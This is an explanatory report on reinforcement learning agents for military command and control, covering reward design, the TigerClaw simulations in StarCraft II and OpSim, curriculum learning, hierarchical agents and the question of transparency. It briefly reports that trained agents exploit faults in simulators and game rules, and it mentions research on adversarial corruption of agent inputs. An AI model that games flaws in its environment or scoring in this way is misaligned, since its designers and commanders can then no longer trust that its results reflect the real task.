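# Reinforcement learning for military command decisions and the problem of transparency

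## Command decisions and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers in armed forces and defence laboratories, including the US Army Research Laboratory and the US Military Academy at West Point, are testing whether a program trained this way could help run a battle by working out where units should move and when they should attack. Almost all of this work takes place in simulation. The trained program, or agent, issues orders or proposes plans using a rule it learned in training, which nobody wrote down, so a commander relying on it has to ask how much people can find out about that rule.

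Headquarters already use data-fusion software to merge sensor reports into one picture of the battlefield, and language models to draft and summarise plans. Unlike these other kinds of AI, an RL agent learns its tactics by fighting simulated battles, usually many thousands of them.

### From mission to order

Command and control (C2) is the work of a commander and staff in planning an operation, giving orders to forces and adjusting as events unfold. The US Army teaches planning as a fixed routine, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) sets out for junior leaders. When a higher headquarters assigns a mission, the staff works out how much time it has, studies the order, the enemy, the ground and its own resources, and separates facts from assumptions. It then develops several courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for carrying out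 the mission, and compares them before the commander chooses one. Each COA has to fit the time and forces available, justify its risks, serve the commander's intent and differ in substance from the others. The Center warns staffs against developing one good COA alongside several throwaways.

The staff then war-games each course of action (COA) on a map, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The operations officer plays the friendly commander, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Other officers track supply, artillery and the effect on civilians, and record the results in a synchronisation matrix, a table showing which unit does what and when. After the war game, the staff compares the COAs using criteria it set beforehand. The commander accepts one, alters it or rejects them all, and the staff writes the order.

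Planning continues after the fighting starts. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), one cell in a division at war controls the current fight, another prepares the next, and a third plans what comes after that. If properly manned, the third cell needs about two days to complete the full planning process. Army trainers who observe division staffs in exercises report that plans tend to go straight from development to targeting without a war game. Small units have even less time. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a West Point study of planning software for squads and platoons, allows six hours for a simulation to return its result.

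### Wargames and simulators

The staff's map exercise is one kind of wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failure is safe. If an automated system makes the decisions, NATO classes the activity as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. An agent's 100,000 battles against a copy of itself are therefore not wargames under NATO's definition.

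A simulator is software that computes how a battle unfolds, and RL agents train in it. A wargame, in which people make the decisions, can use a simulator to calculate losses, but wargames and simulators produce different kinds of evidence. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes wargames as neither reproducible nor predictive, because other players would have decided differently. The purpose of a wargame is to learn from the decisions its players made. A simulator can run the same battle a thousand times and produce statistics, but these describe only the software's model of combat.

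Wargames and combat simulations are slow as ordinarily used. McCarthy, Dahan and White (2024), in *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, note that a wargame of a whole campaign often takes weeks to produce one plan for one setting, while a combat simulation takes months to set up and then assesses one plan at a time.

### Planning aids before machine learning

Attempts to speed up planning with software go back decades. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, list several to which some of them had contributed. In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Joint Force Air Component Commander programme (JFACC). Most of its prototypes kept recalculating the routes and tasks of aircraft as the air battle changed. The Army's Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), from about the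 same time, expanded a rough sketch of a battle into a detailed synchronisation matrix. DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making project (RAID) followed in the early 2000s. Its researchers tried to anticipate the enemy's plan and propose friendly moves, and had most success with game-solving algorithms. DARPA's Deep Green, later in that decade, aimed to simulate many ways a commander's plan might unfold, so that staff could prepare options before they needed them.

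According to Narayanan and colleagues, JFACC, CADET and RAID shared a weakness. People had to define the problem in a precise and rigid form before the software could solve it. The tools tended to work well within that form, but a new weapon or tactic meant long, expensive rework by hand. The rule-based systems of the 1980s had the same problem, as each added rule interacted with the old ones until nobody could maintain the whole system. RL offered the prospect of a program that would learn both the problem and its solution from experience, with little manual programming.

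Designers no longer write the tactics, but they still have to write the simulator and the scoring rule, and they must add a new weapon to the simulator before any agent can learn to use it. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) wanted a simulator that ran faster than real time and in many copies at once, let a program read the situation and send orders, varied the conditions from battle to battle, and modelled terrain, visibility and weapons realistically. They found none that did all of this and adapted the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. They also cite Walsh and colleagues, who rated ten games against ten command-and-control processes and concluded that real tasks differ greatly from the games, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

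### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical form of an RL problem is the Markov decision process. As Corbett sets it out, it has five parts:

- The state, s, describes the situation, for instance the positions of friendly and enemy troops.
- An action, a, is something the agent can do, such as moving one step or firing.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
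- The reward, R(s, a), is the number the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s. It comes from the reward function, the scoring rule that the designers write.
- The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much later rewards count.

The agent learns a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the description of the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

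Transitions are the least intuitive part. The campaign model of McCarthy and colleagues gives a clear military example, although it is a two-player game solved by calculation, without RL. Its state records which side holds each objective. An attack on an objective that the defender has not reinforced succeeds with probability α. If the defender sends reinforcements, they stop the attack with probability ρ, so the attacker's chance of success falls to α(1 − ρ). With α at 0.6 and ρ at 0.5, reinforcing cuts that chance from 60 to 30 per cent. Wargamers, planners and weapons experts have to supply the model's probabilities. An RL agent is usually not given such probabilities. It learns from repeated trials in which the simulator computes an outcome and the agent receives the new state and a reward.

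Training aims at the highest expected return. The return G from time t onwards is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a unit has to reach a bridge. The short route takes two moves, but the second carries a 30 per cent chance of an ambush that ends the mission. The long route takes six moves and is safe. The designers award 10 points for reaching the bridge and deduct 5 for an ambush. Before discounting, the short route is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points on average. Those points come on the second move, so they are multiplied by the discount factor γ once. The long route always earns 10 points, but they come on the sixth move, so they are multiplied by γ five times.

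| Discount factor γ | Short route (5.5 × γ) | Long route (10 × γ⁵) | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.45 | 9.51 | Long |
| 0.90 | 4.95 | 5.90 | Long |
| 0.80 | 4.40 | 3.28 | Short |

The agent switches to the short route when γ falls below about 0.86, although the ground, the enemy and the points are the same in every row. At 0.80 it takes the short route, despite a three-in-ten chance of ambush, because the four extra moves on the long route would reduce the value of arriving by 59 per cent. If every move were half as long, so that the routes took four and twelve moves, the agent with a γ of 0.90 would also take the short route, because the same delay would count as twice as many moves.

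The effect also appears outside toy cases. Boron and Darken trained agents to attack a static defender in small, turn-based engagements. Goecks and colleagues report that one of the main results was that the discount factor could steer the agents' behaviour towards different principles of war, such as mass, the concentration of strength at one point. A γ close to 1 does not remove the problem. Corbett used 0.99, a common choice, which makes a reward 500 decisions away count for less than one per cent of the same reward now.

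An agent in training is not given the 30 per cent figure, so it cannot do the sums in the table. It begins with more or less random moves, collects returns, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. This takes many attempts. If the first few trips down the short route happen to succeed, the agent may settle on that route before it has tried the long one often enough to estimate its value. RL methods therefore include some way of making the agent keep trying other actions.

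With two routes, a table with one entry per situation is enough. In the model of McCarthy and colleagues, six objectives that either side can hold give 64 possible states. Twenty give more than a million, even without counting tanks or fuel. Deep RL replaces the table with a deep neural network, a many-layered mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. Because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, it also gives an answer in situations that did not occur in training, though the answer may not be a good one. The rule for choosing actions is now spread across all the weights, so no one can simply read it off.

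Three training methods recur in the military work:

- Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) runs many copies of the agent in parallel, which widens the range of situations they explore. An "actor" picks actions, a "critic" estimates the return to expect, and training strengthens the actions that beat the estimate.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy can shift in a single update, so that one lucky batch of battles cannot overturn what the agent has already learned. OpenAI used it, on thousands of graphics processors over ten months, for the agents that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2.
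- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied and reuses old experience instead of discarding it. Corbett chose it for its stability, its economy with data and its built-in push to explore.

### What people mean by transparency

Someone who asks for a "transparent" agent may want to know why it chose an action, what it will do next, or how its makers built and tested it. Progress on one of these questions may not help answer the other two.

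Army staffs already expect reasons from one another. When they brief a COA, the Center for Army Lessons Learned requires them to give its rationale, including why the units are placed where they are on the sketch. An agent is explainable to the degree that a person can learn, truthfully and usefully, why it chose an action. A faithful explanation reports what determined the decision. In the bridge example with γ at 0.80, it would be that delay reduces the expected discounted reward more than the risk of ambush does. "We needed to surprise the enemy" would be better received in a briefing, but it would be false because nothing in the reward function concerns surprise.

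A commander in the middle of an operation may care less about why an agent acts than about what it will do next. Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what the agent will do in a given situation. An officer who has watched it take the short route in two hundred runs can forecast the next run without knowing why it chooses that route. Knowing why does not guarantee a good forecast, however. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, and if the agent draws its action from them, the same situation can produce different orders on different days. Even an officer who knows the discount factor γ and every line of the reward function may be unable to predict what a large network will do when the enemy blocks the road with something the simulator never contained.

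Outside inspection covers the record behind the agent: the reward function, the simulator, the training scenarios and the test results, including failures. A test agency or an ally can have full access to this record even if nobody can explain the agent's individual decisions. A contractor could also sell the bridge planner as a sealed product, even though its whole rule fits on one line. An inspector with the training settings would find the 0.80 within minutes, while an officer who saw only the agent's choices would know only that the unit keeps taking the dangerous road.

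## How a simulated commander is built and trained

An agent that commands tanks, infantry, mortars and helicopters at once has far more choices than the one in the bridge example, which had one unit and two routes. Its designers must decide what it can see, which orders it can give and what earns it points. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have published these decisions for a simulated commander that fights a battle called TigerClaw. They started in late 2019, and the laboratory was still using the same battle in its papers in 2024.

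### The TigerClaw scenario

Army experts at the Captain's Career Course in Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the TigerClaw scenario, a hypothetical attack. A blue task force must cross the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry riverbed, destroy the red force defending it, and seize an area called Objective Lion so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. The laboratory describes the operation as brigade-scale, although the red side is only a mechanised infantry battalion with an artillery battery attached.

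The researchers first rebuilt the battle in StarCraft II. They drew a desert map of 256 by 256 tiles, the largest the game allows, with an impassable wadi and a few crossing points. Then they converted the game's science-fiction units into military ones, turning the siege tank into armour, for example, and an aircraft called the Banshee into Army aviation. According to Narayanan and colleagues, they took unit speeds from the scenario's written orders and weapon ranges from open sources, but had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive. They chose values that kept the fight balanced, so the odds of a successful crossing depend partly on that choice.

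Other details were lost in the conversion. A StarCraft II unit usually has one weapon, while a real company has several kinds. The written scenario gives the blue side air defence and unmanned aircraft, but neither is on the list of converted units. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a later study that tried a language model on the same map, reports 16 blue units, nine of them armour, and 17 red units, twelve of them mechanised infantry.

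Blue units hold their fire unless the agent or a human player orders them to attack. The researchers controlled the red force with either a fixed script of movements or the game's built-in computer player, set to launch an all-out attack.

### What the agent sees

In the first version, the agent received 20 images of 64 by 64 points at every step. Seven covered the whole map and 13 covered the part on screen. Each image showed one kind of information, such as unit type or where units can travel. The agent also received 13 numbers describing things like resources and build queues, which are left over from the ordinary game, where players build their armies as they fight. In total, the input came to about 82,000 numbers per step.

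Convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, condensed the images. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer then carried information from one step to the next. An agent needs memory when the game's "fog of war" is on, because a red unit that drives out of sight also vanishes from the images. Without memory, the agent would choose its next order as if that unit had never been there.

In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022), Waytowich, Hare and colleagues simplified the input to one 256-by-256 image of the battlefield and a list of 287 numbers, including each unit's type, position and health.

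### What the agent can order

To give an order in StarCraft II, the player selects a unit, picks an action such as attack, move or patrol, and clicks on a point. The first version of the agent chose the point from a 64 by 64 grid, which gave it 4,096 possible destinations for each order. At full resolution, the map has 65,536 points. If each of the 16 blue units could either hold or attack towards any of those points, there would be about 10⁷⁷ possible sets of orders at any moment. An agent that begins by giving random orders could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

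Waytowich and colleagues therefore divided the map into a grid of three by three. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, describe the full set of restrictions:

- The blue units form five groups: aviation, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and tanks. Every unit in a group receives the same order.
- A group can either hold or attack. If it attacks, it moves to its destination and fires at any enemy that comes within range on the way.
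- The destination is the centre of one of the nine map areas.

Each group now has ten options, so the whole force has 100,000 (10⁵) combinations. The network reduces the problem further by handling one group at a time. It produces two numbers for hold or attack, three for left, centre or right, and three for top, centre or bottom. The program converts these numbers into probabilities and uses them to pick the group's order at random.

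This makes the problem learnable, but it removes much of what a commander decides. Each area is about 85 tiles wide, and all nine armour units have to head for the same point in it. The agent cannot split its tanks between two crossings, keep a platoon in reserve, tell a unit to move without fighting, or pick a particular target. It keeps some control over timing because it can hold a group before sending it forward.

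In the *COA-GPT* study, by contrast, each unit received its own order, either to attack towards a map coordinate or to engage a named enemy unit. The scripted human feedback to the language model was to leave one bridge to the scout and split most of the other units into two groups, one for each red artillery unit. With the nine-area grid, an agent could divide the force only by type, for instance sending the tanks one way and the mechanised infantry another. A staff officer comparing COAs would want to know where each company goes and which unit supports it, but the grid agent's orders are not that detailed.

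### How the agent is scored

The reward function for the StarCraft II version has four entries:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A blue unit crosses the wadi | +10 |
| A blue unit retreats back across it | −10 |
| A red unit is destroyed | +10 |
| A blue unit is destroyed | −10 |

The researchers marked regions on the map and attached triggers to them. For example, a trigger adds 10 points to the score when a blue unit enters the region beyond the wadi.

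Under these values, trading one blue unit for one red unit leaves the score unchanged, and losing a scout lowers it as much as losing a tank platoon. A unit that crosses the wadi and is then destroyed has a net score of zero, the same as one that never moved. None of the four entries gives points for reaching Objective Lion, although seizing it is the purpose of the mission. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards drawn from the commander's intent, including one for keeping units together as teams.

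### Training in StarCraft II

The agent learned by A3C, with 20 copies fighting at once. According to Goecks and colleagues, training took 8,000 battles against the game's built-in computer player, which follows hand-written rules. The researchers then tested the trained agent in 100 more battles and compared it with a program that gave random orders and with a human who played ten battles. On average, the agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer blue units.

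The figure of 8,000 battles may not reflect the full amount of training. Goecks and colleagues also write that their StarCraft II agents needed over 40 million training steps to reach satisfactory results, and that the simulator produced 8 million steps, or 12,800 battles, a day. At that average of 625 steps per battle, 8,000 battles would supply only 5 million steps, about an eighth of what they say was needed.

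### Training in OpSim

The laboratory also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator made by Cole Engineering Services. Staff can use OpSim within the Army's command-post software to compare plans. OpSim's designers did not intend it for machine learning, so the researchers had to add an interface that let an agent read the situation and send orders.

The OpSim agent received 17 items of information and no images. The items included damage, position, fuel, ammunition, the enemies its sensors had detected, and the distance and direction to its goal. It chose from 12 actions, such as moving forward, speeding up, halting, firing and calling for artillery. These actions give much finer control than "attack the top-left area" and are closer to driving a unit than to commanding a brigade.

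The scoring was also different. The agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. A unit that stayed 20 kilometres away would therefore lose the agent 0.2 points a step, and after five steps the penalty would equal that for the unit's destruction. This gave the agent a strong reason to advance.

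The researchers trained the agent with A2C, a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update together. With 39 copies running, the agent fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours. In 100 test battles, the researchers compared the agent with a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine.

| Average per battle | Rule-based commander | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue casualties | about 4 | 0.4 |
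| Red casualties | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The agent used a recognisable tactic that nobody had programmed. It attacked only with its armour and infantry companies, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept more vulnerable units out of the fight.

Narayanan and colleagues describe a run of 482,000 battles that preceded the published result. After that run, the team changed how the agent received positions and how it was rewarded for its goals. A further run of 175,000 battles cut average blue losses to 0.5.

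### How strong the evidence is

Goecks and colleagues overstate the comparison with the human player when they conclude that their agents "outperform significantly both human and doctrine-based baselines". In their results section, they describe the agent's score as comparable to the human's and slightly better, and ten games by one player are too few to establish a small difference. The agent had also learned over thousands of battles what beats this particular computer opponent, and a more practised human might well have scored higher.

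The OpSim result is stronger, because a tenfold drop in blue casualties over 100 battles is very unlikely to be luck. But success was measured by casualties, and the agent had trained on a score that counted them, while the rule-based commander was following doctrine. The experiment shows that RL can beat one set of hand-written rules in one simulator. The researchers did not test the agent against an experienced staff planning the same attack, which could be much harder to beat.

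Both agents were also tested on the same scenario they trained on. Goecks and Waytowich describe StarCraft II as mostly deterministic, with most of the randomness in TigerClaw coming from weapon speed, so the 100 StarCraft II tests were close to repeats of one battle against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Neither experiment included a held-out scenario, so the results don't show whether the agents had learned to attack across a river or only to win TigerClaw.

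### What a training simulator needs

The two versions of TigerClaw differ in how well they meet the requirements of Goecks and colleagues:

| Requirement | Modified StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| An interface for reading the situation and sending orders | Available in an existing research toolkit | Added by the researchers |
| Battles that run faster than real time | 12,800 a day with 35 parallel workers | 212,000 in 44 hours with 39 parallel workers |
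| Many copies running at once, ideally on several machines | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions that vary during training | Fog of war switched on or off between experiments | Little variation in equipment or terrain |
| Realistic terrain, movement, visibility, communications and weapons | Estimated damage and health, usually one weapon per unit | Includes sensor ranges, fuel and ammunition |

Simulation speed matters most because an agent's early trials are mostly useless. The OpSim version of TigerClaw represents about five hours of fighting, so 212,000 such battles played one after another in real time would take 121 years. Speed also limits how many designs researchers can try, because every change to the reward function or the agent's inputs requires retraining. Goecks and colleagues found StarCraft II too slow even at 12,800 battles a day.

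A simulator's advertised speed can be a poor guide to training time. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, report that OpSim can run more than 100,000 times faster than real time. At that rate, a single copy could simulate a million five-hour battles in about 50 hours, but their training run of roughly that size took two weeks with 100 parallel workers. Most of the time must have gone on work other than simulating combat, presumably passing information to the agent, computing its orders and updating the network.

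Simulators built for people can be unsuitable for a different reason. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, part of the documentation for the agent-training package Abmarl, explains that the military combat simulator JCATS is too slow for RL in its interactive mode because it slows itself down so that a human can keep up. Its batch mode requires a plan file written in advance, whereas an RL agent has to choose its orders as the battle unfolds.

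Others at the laboratory doubted that existing military simulators were the right place to start. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) lists OpSim among ageing tools that are poorly suited to developing AI, and calls existing algorithms "woefully inadequate for complex decision-making". The team built a simpler war game, ARL Battlespace, which leaves out local terrain to focus on cooperation and deception. In the National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), an outside panel found that every team it reviewed in the laboratory's military information sciences programme seemed to use its own simulation tools, and recommended a shared platform. In TigerClaw, for example, the StarCraft II and OpSim agents had different inputs, orders and scores, so their results cannot be compared directly.

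Training can also reveal faults in the simulator, because agents find and exploit them. *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (Park, Vindiola and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happened with OpSim.

### Learning from one human demonstration

Waytowich and colleagues tried to reduce blind exploration with a method called automatic curriculum learning, which uses a recording of one battle played by a human. The simulation replays the human's orders up to a point near the end, and then the agent takes over. At first the agent has only a few enemy units left to destroy, so it can earn points even with poor tactics. Once it has finished at least 50 battles with scores close to the human's, the starting point moves back by 20 per cent of the battle. This repeats until the agent can fight the whole battle itself. The exact starting point varies a little each time so that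 the agent does not memorise a single position.

The researchers compared it with ordinary RL. Every agent fought about 112,000 battles against the built-in computer player, some with the battlefield image and some with the unit data alone. The last column below shows average losses converted into points with the reward function, excluding points for crossing the wadi.

| Commander | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from losses |
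|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Curriculum, with image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Curriculum, unit data only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary RL, with image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary RL, unit data only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

The demonstration clearly helped the agent that could see the terrain. That agent lost almost as few units as the human, while the agents trained by ordinary RL took heavy losses to win their points. Waytowich and colleagues say their best agent matched the human expert, but it did so only in blue losses. The human destroyed about four more red units per battle, worth nearly 40 points.

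These figures also weaken the original StarCraft II result. In 2021 an A3C agent reportedly lost fewer units than a human after 8,000 battles. A year later, A3C agents without a curriculum fought 14 times as many battles and lost at least four times as many units as the human. The inputs and available orders had changed, and the human player may have been different or more practised. Whether an agent plays as well as a person therefore depends heavily on the setup and on the person.

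An agent that never reaches the required score stays stuck at one stage of the curriculum, and the researchers still had to adjust the training settings extensively before the agent would learn reliably.

Goecks and Waytowich later compared these agents with a human expert who played 15 games and with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The human had the highest average score, the fewest blue casualties and the most red ones. The language model wrote one set of orders at the start of each battle. It scored higher on average than all the RL agents without any training battles or human feedback, although it lost more blue units. The RL scores came from the earlier paper, and the comparison again covered only TigerClaw, but the result still counts against a method that needed 112,000 battles to prepare for that one scenario.

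### Later agents

The choice of training method also made a large difference. Dabholkar and colleagues, who mainly studied what happens when an enemy corrupts an agent's inputs, trained TigerClaw agents with both A3C and PPO. The PPO agent scored clearly higher despite having fewer training battles, by their figures about 134,000 compared with about 376,000 for the A3C agent.

The researchers also trained agents on a second map, based on the area around Fort Irwin in California, to test whether the same design could learn a defensive task. On this map, the blue force defends, the red force attacks, and the reward function gives points only for destroying units. Each agent still trained on the same map used to test it, and the red force still followed a fixed policy.

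In OpSim, Park and colleagues gave their agent more information about the battle, with 481 numbers in all, 37 for each of the 13 blue units. The agent could choose from 14 actions. They sorted red equipment into ten categories and gave the agent a count for each, which kept the input the same length however many enemies appeared. They also blocked orders that made no sense, such as firing before a unit had acquired a target.

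They recorded how the agent's tactics developed:

- At the start, its units scattered at random.
- After about 30,000 battles, it had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, but its ground units did not reach their goals.
- After 420,000 battles, its armour was calling for artillery support as it advanced on the red headquarters.
- After about 950,000, an armoured company was taking a northern route to avoid detection and attack the red artillery early. The human-written plan had used a different route.

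In ten test runs, the final agent destroyed the whole red force, and most blue units remained fully capable. The agent worked out how to reach its goal locations and whom to attack on the way. But people had already chosen those locations in the written operation order, and the designers wrote a reward function that penalised units for being away from them. Park and colleagues' description of the agent as learning from scratch, without any previous knowledge, is therefore true only of its tactics.

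The new agent opened with helicopters, whereas the one in the 2021 experiment had fought with armour and infantry. The researchers had also changed the inputs and the scoring, so the difference cannot be attributed to longer training alone. Treating either plan as the best solution to TigerClaw would be risky.

The red force in these tests followed a fixed plan written by people. When Park and colleagues let both sides learn, each kept adapting to the other, which made the results hard to interpret. The agent also knew the full state of every blue unit throughout the battle, as they acknowledge, whereas a real headquarters depends on reports that can arrive late or not at all.

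Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the all-seeing commander in TigerClaw with a separate agent for each blue unit. Each agent sees only its surroundings and exchanges short coded messages with the others. It combines these messages with what it sees to estimate the position and condition of every unit on both sides. The estimates were within 5 per cent of the true values, but to learn to make them, the agents needed the simulator to supply the true state of the whole battlefield during training, including the position of every hidden enemy.

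## From small simulated battles to military headquarters

The TigerClaw agents commanded 16 units or fewer, in one battle on one map. A headquarters commands much larger forces and has to plan a new battle each time. RL agents have often performed poorly when researchers have enlarged the simulated battles. The AI tools that headquarters use in 2026 mostly rely on other methods.

### Why larger battles are harder to learn

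Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, encountered the problem in experiments with Atlatl, a simple combat simulation built at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their earlier agents, which controlled units one by one, learned successfully on boards of up to five by five hexagons. On a ten-by-ten board, agents of this kind lost heavily to a short hand-written script.

The number of possible situations explains much of this. Six units on 25 hexagons can be arranged in about 128 million ways if no two share a hexagon. Twelve units on 100 hexagons can be arranged in about 5 × 10²³ ways. Doubling the units and quadrupling the board therefore multiplies the number of arrangements by about four million billion, even before counting each unit's strength or the terrain. The number of possible orders also grows quickly. TigerClaw's five groups had 100,000 possible sets of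 orders, and ten such groups would have ten billion.

A neural network lets the agent learn without seeing every arrangement, but the agent still needs many examples of each kind because a reward gives little indication of which order earned it. If a force takes a town after 60 orders to a dozen units, the decisive order may have been an early move that kept the tanks out of range. The agent can identify that order only by fighting many similar battles in which some orders differ. Longer battles with more units involve more orders to tell apart and take longer to simulate.

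### A learned manager over scripted units

Black and Darken's answer was to let the agent learn only part of the job. Their learned "manager" commands three units and decides where they should go, while a script decides how they move and fight:

1. The manager chooses one of 49 objective areas, each made up of a central hexagon and the two rings around it.
2. Its units move towards the area, and attack any enemy that comes within range on the way.
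3. Inside the area, the script compares the strength of the two sides and adopts an offensive or defensive posture. Each unit attacks an enemy within range or, if there is none, moves according to its distance from enemies and cities.
4. When all the surviving units have arrived, the manager chooses again.

The manager receives the battlefield as a coarse seven-by-seven grid, whatever the size of the board. Each of its decisions covers many moves, so it has far fewer decisions to learn from. Black and Darken trained it with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each available action and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

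In the test battles, each side had six or nine units and 20 turns, with one or two cities to capture. Blue's score was the points it earned for damaging red units and holding cities, minus the points red earned the same way. The researchers trained five managers for 10 million steps each, starting from different random seeds, which gave each one a different set of ten scenarios. They did the same with agents that controlled every unit directly. Each trained agent then fought 100,000 battles against the scripted opponent, and the script also played against itself.

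| Random seed | Script alone | RL controlling each unit | Learned manager, scripted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |
| Average | 44.8 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

Black and Darken give the script's average as −0.9, but their five figures average 44.8. The ranking is the same with either average. The manager's lead of 490 points is large, roughly what blue would gain by holding the only city for half the battle. The manager also beat the script on every seed, although it barely finished ahead of its opponent on the fourth.

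However, the manager was probably tested only on familiar battles. The script's average against itself ranges from −117 to 263. Averages over 100,000 fresh scenarios would hardly vary that much, so the tests must have reused a small set, presumably the ten from training. The manager also faced the same opponent it had trained against. The agents that controlled every unit were still improving when training stopped. Their scores show that 10 million steps were too few, but not what a much longer run would achieve.

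Success also depended on keeping hand-written tactics, which RL was supposed to replace. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation that includes a chapter on the hybrid design, describes a more ambitious hierarchy with learned agents at several levels, but it did not improve performance in its first tests. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026), layered designs slow the exponential growth in combinations of orders, but they also rely heavily on human experts and are poor at finding a useful division of labour by themselves.

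### Has RL won a large battle?

RL has outperformed hard-coded agents in some combat simulations. In OpSim, the Army Research Laboratory's agent lost a tenth as many units as a rule-based commander, and Black and Darken's own manager beat a script. Black and Darken's claim that RL in combat simulations for wargaming "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents" is therefore too strong if read literally. It is more plausible for larger simulations, and they explain it by saying that RL works in small settings but often performs poorly when researchers scale them up. The OpSim agent commanded a small number of units in one scenario. In the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, the human expert still scored higher than every RL agent in the comparison by Goecks and Waytowich.

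The conclusion may also predate its publication, since the hybrid design was already in Black's dissertation in June 2024. The StarCraft work of 2026 still treats the growth in combinations as an obstacle, which suggests that nobody has found a general solution. A larger success could exist in classified work. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature military planning systems are.

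Computing power accounts for part of the gap. RL has beaten leading human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are far more complicated than a board of 100 hexagons. Black and Darken deliberately kept to a budget far below what OpenAI spent on Dota 2. A defence ministry could afford many more simulated battles, but these would help only if the simulated problem resembled the real one.

### How command differs from a game

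In 2021, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, examined that resemblance for the US Air Force. RAND's *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* compares ten games with ten command processes, and Goecks and colleagues cited this comparison. The games and test problems ranged from noughts and crosses to StarCraft II, and the processes from planning air attacks to finding isolated personnel. The researchers scored each on ten features that make a problem difficult, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). Thirty per cent of the scores for the games were above zero, compared with 93 per cent for the command processes.

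Trivial games such as noughts and crosses widen that gap. The scores for StarCraft II, on which TigerClaw runs, and for the Army's own planning process make a fairer comparison:

| Source of difficulty | StarCraft II | Army planning process |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 4 | 1 |
| Changing conditions and rules | 0 | 3 |
| Number of situations and actions | 2 | 2 |
| Parts that cannot be solved separately | 3 | 3 |
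| Scarce data | 0 | 3 |
| Noise and deception | 1 | 3 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 2 |
| Missing information | 2 | 2 |
| Serious consequences | 0 | 3 |

The two have the same score for the number of situations and actions, which Black and Darken's simpler agents could not handle. RAND attributes this to planners being able to ignore much of the detail. For example, someone planning a Tomahawk missile strike sets the points on the route and leaves the flying to the missile. The learned manager simplifies its task similarly, by leaving the fighting to a script. Even if this solved the problem of size, most of the other differences would remain.

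A game's rules stay fixed, but for the crew managing the sensors on a radar aircraft, the enemy's forces, the rules for identifying aircraft and the special instructions can change daily. If an agent had learned from a million simulated battles under last month's rules, its designers would have to update the simulator and retrain it.

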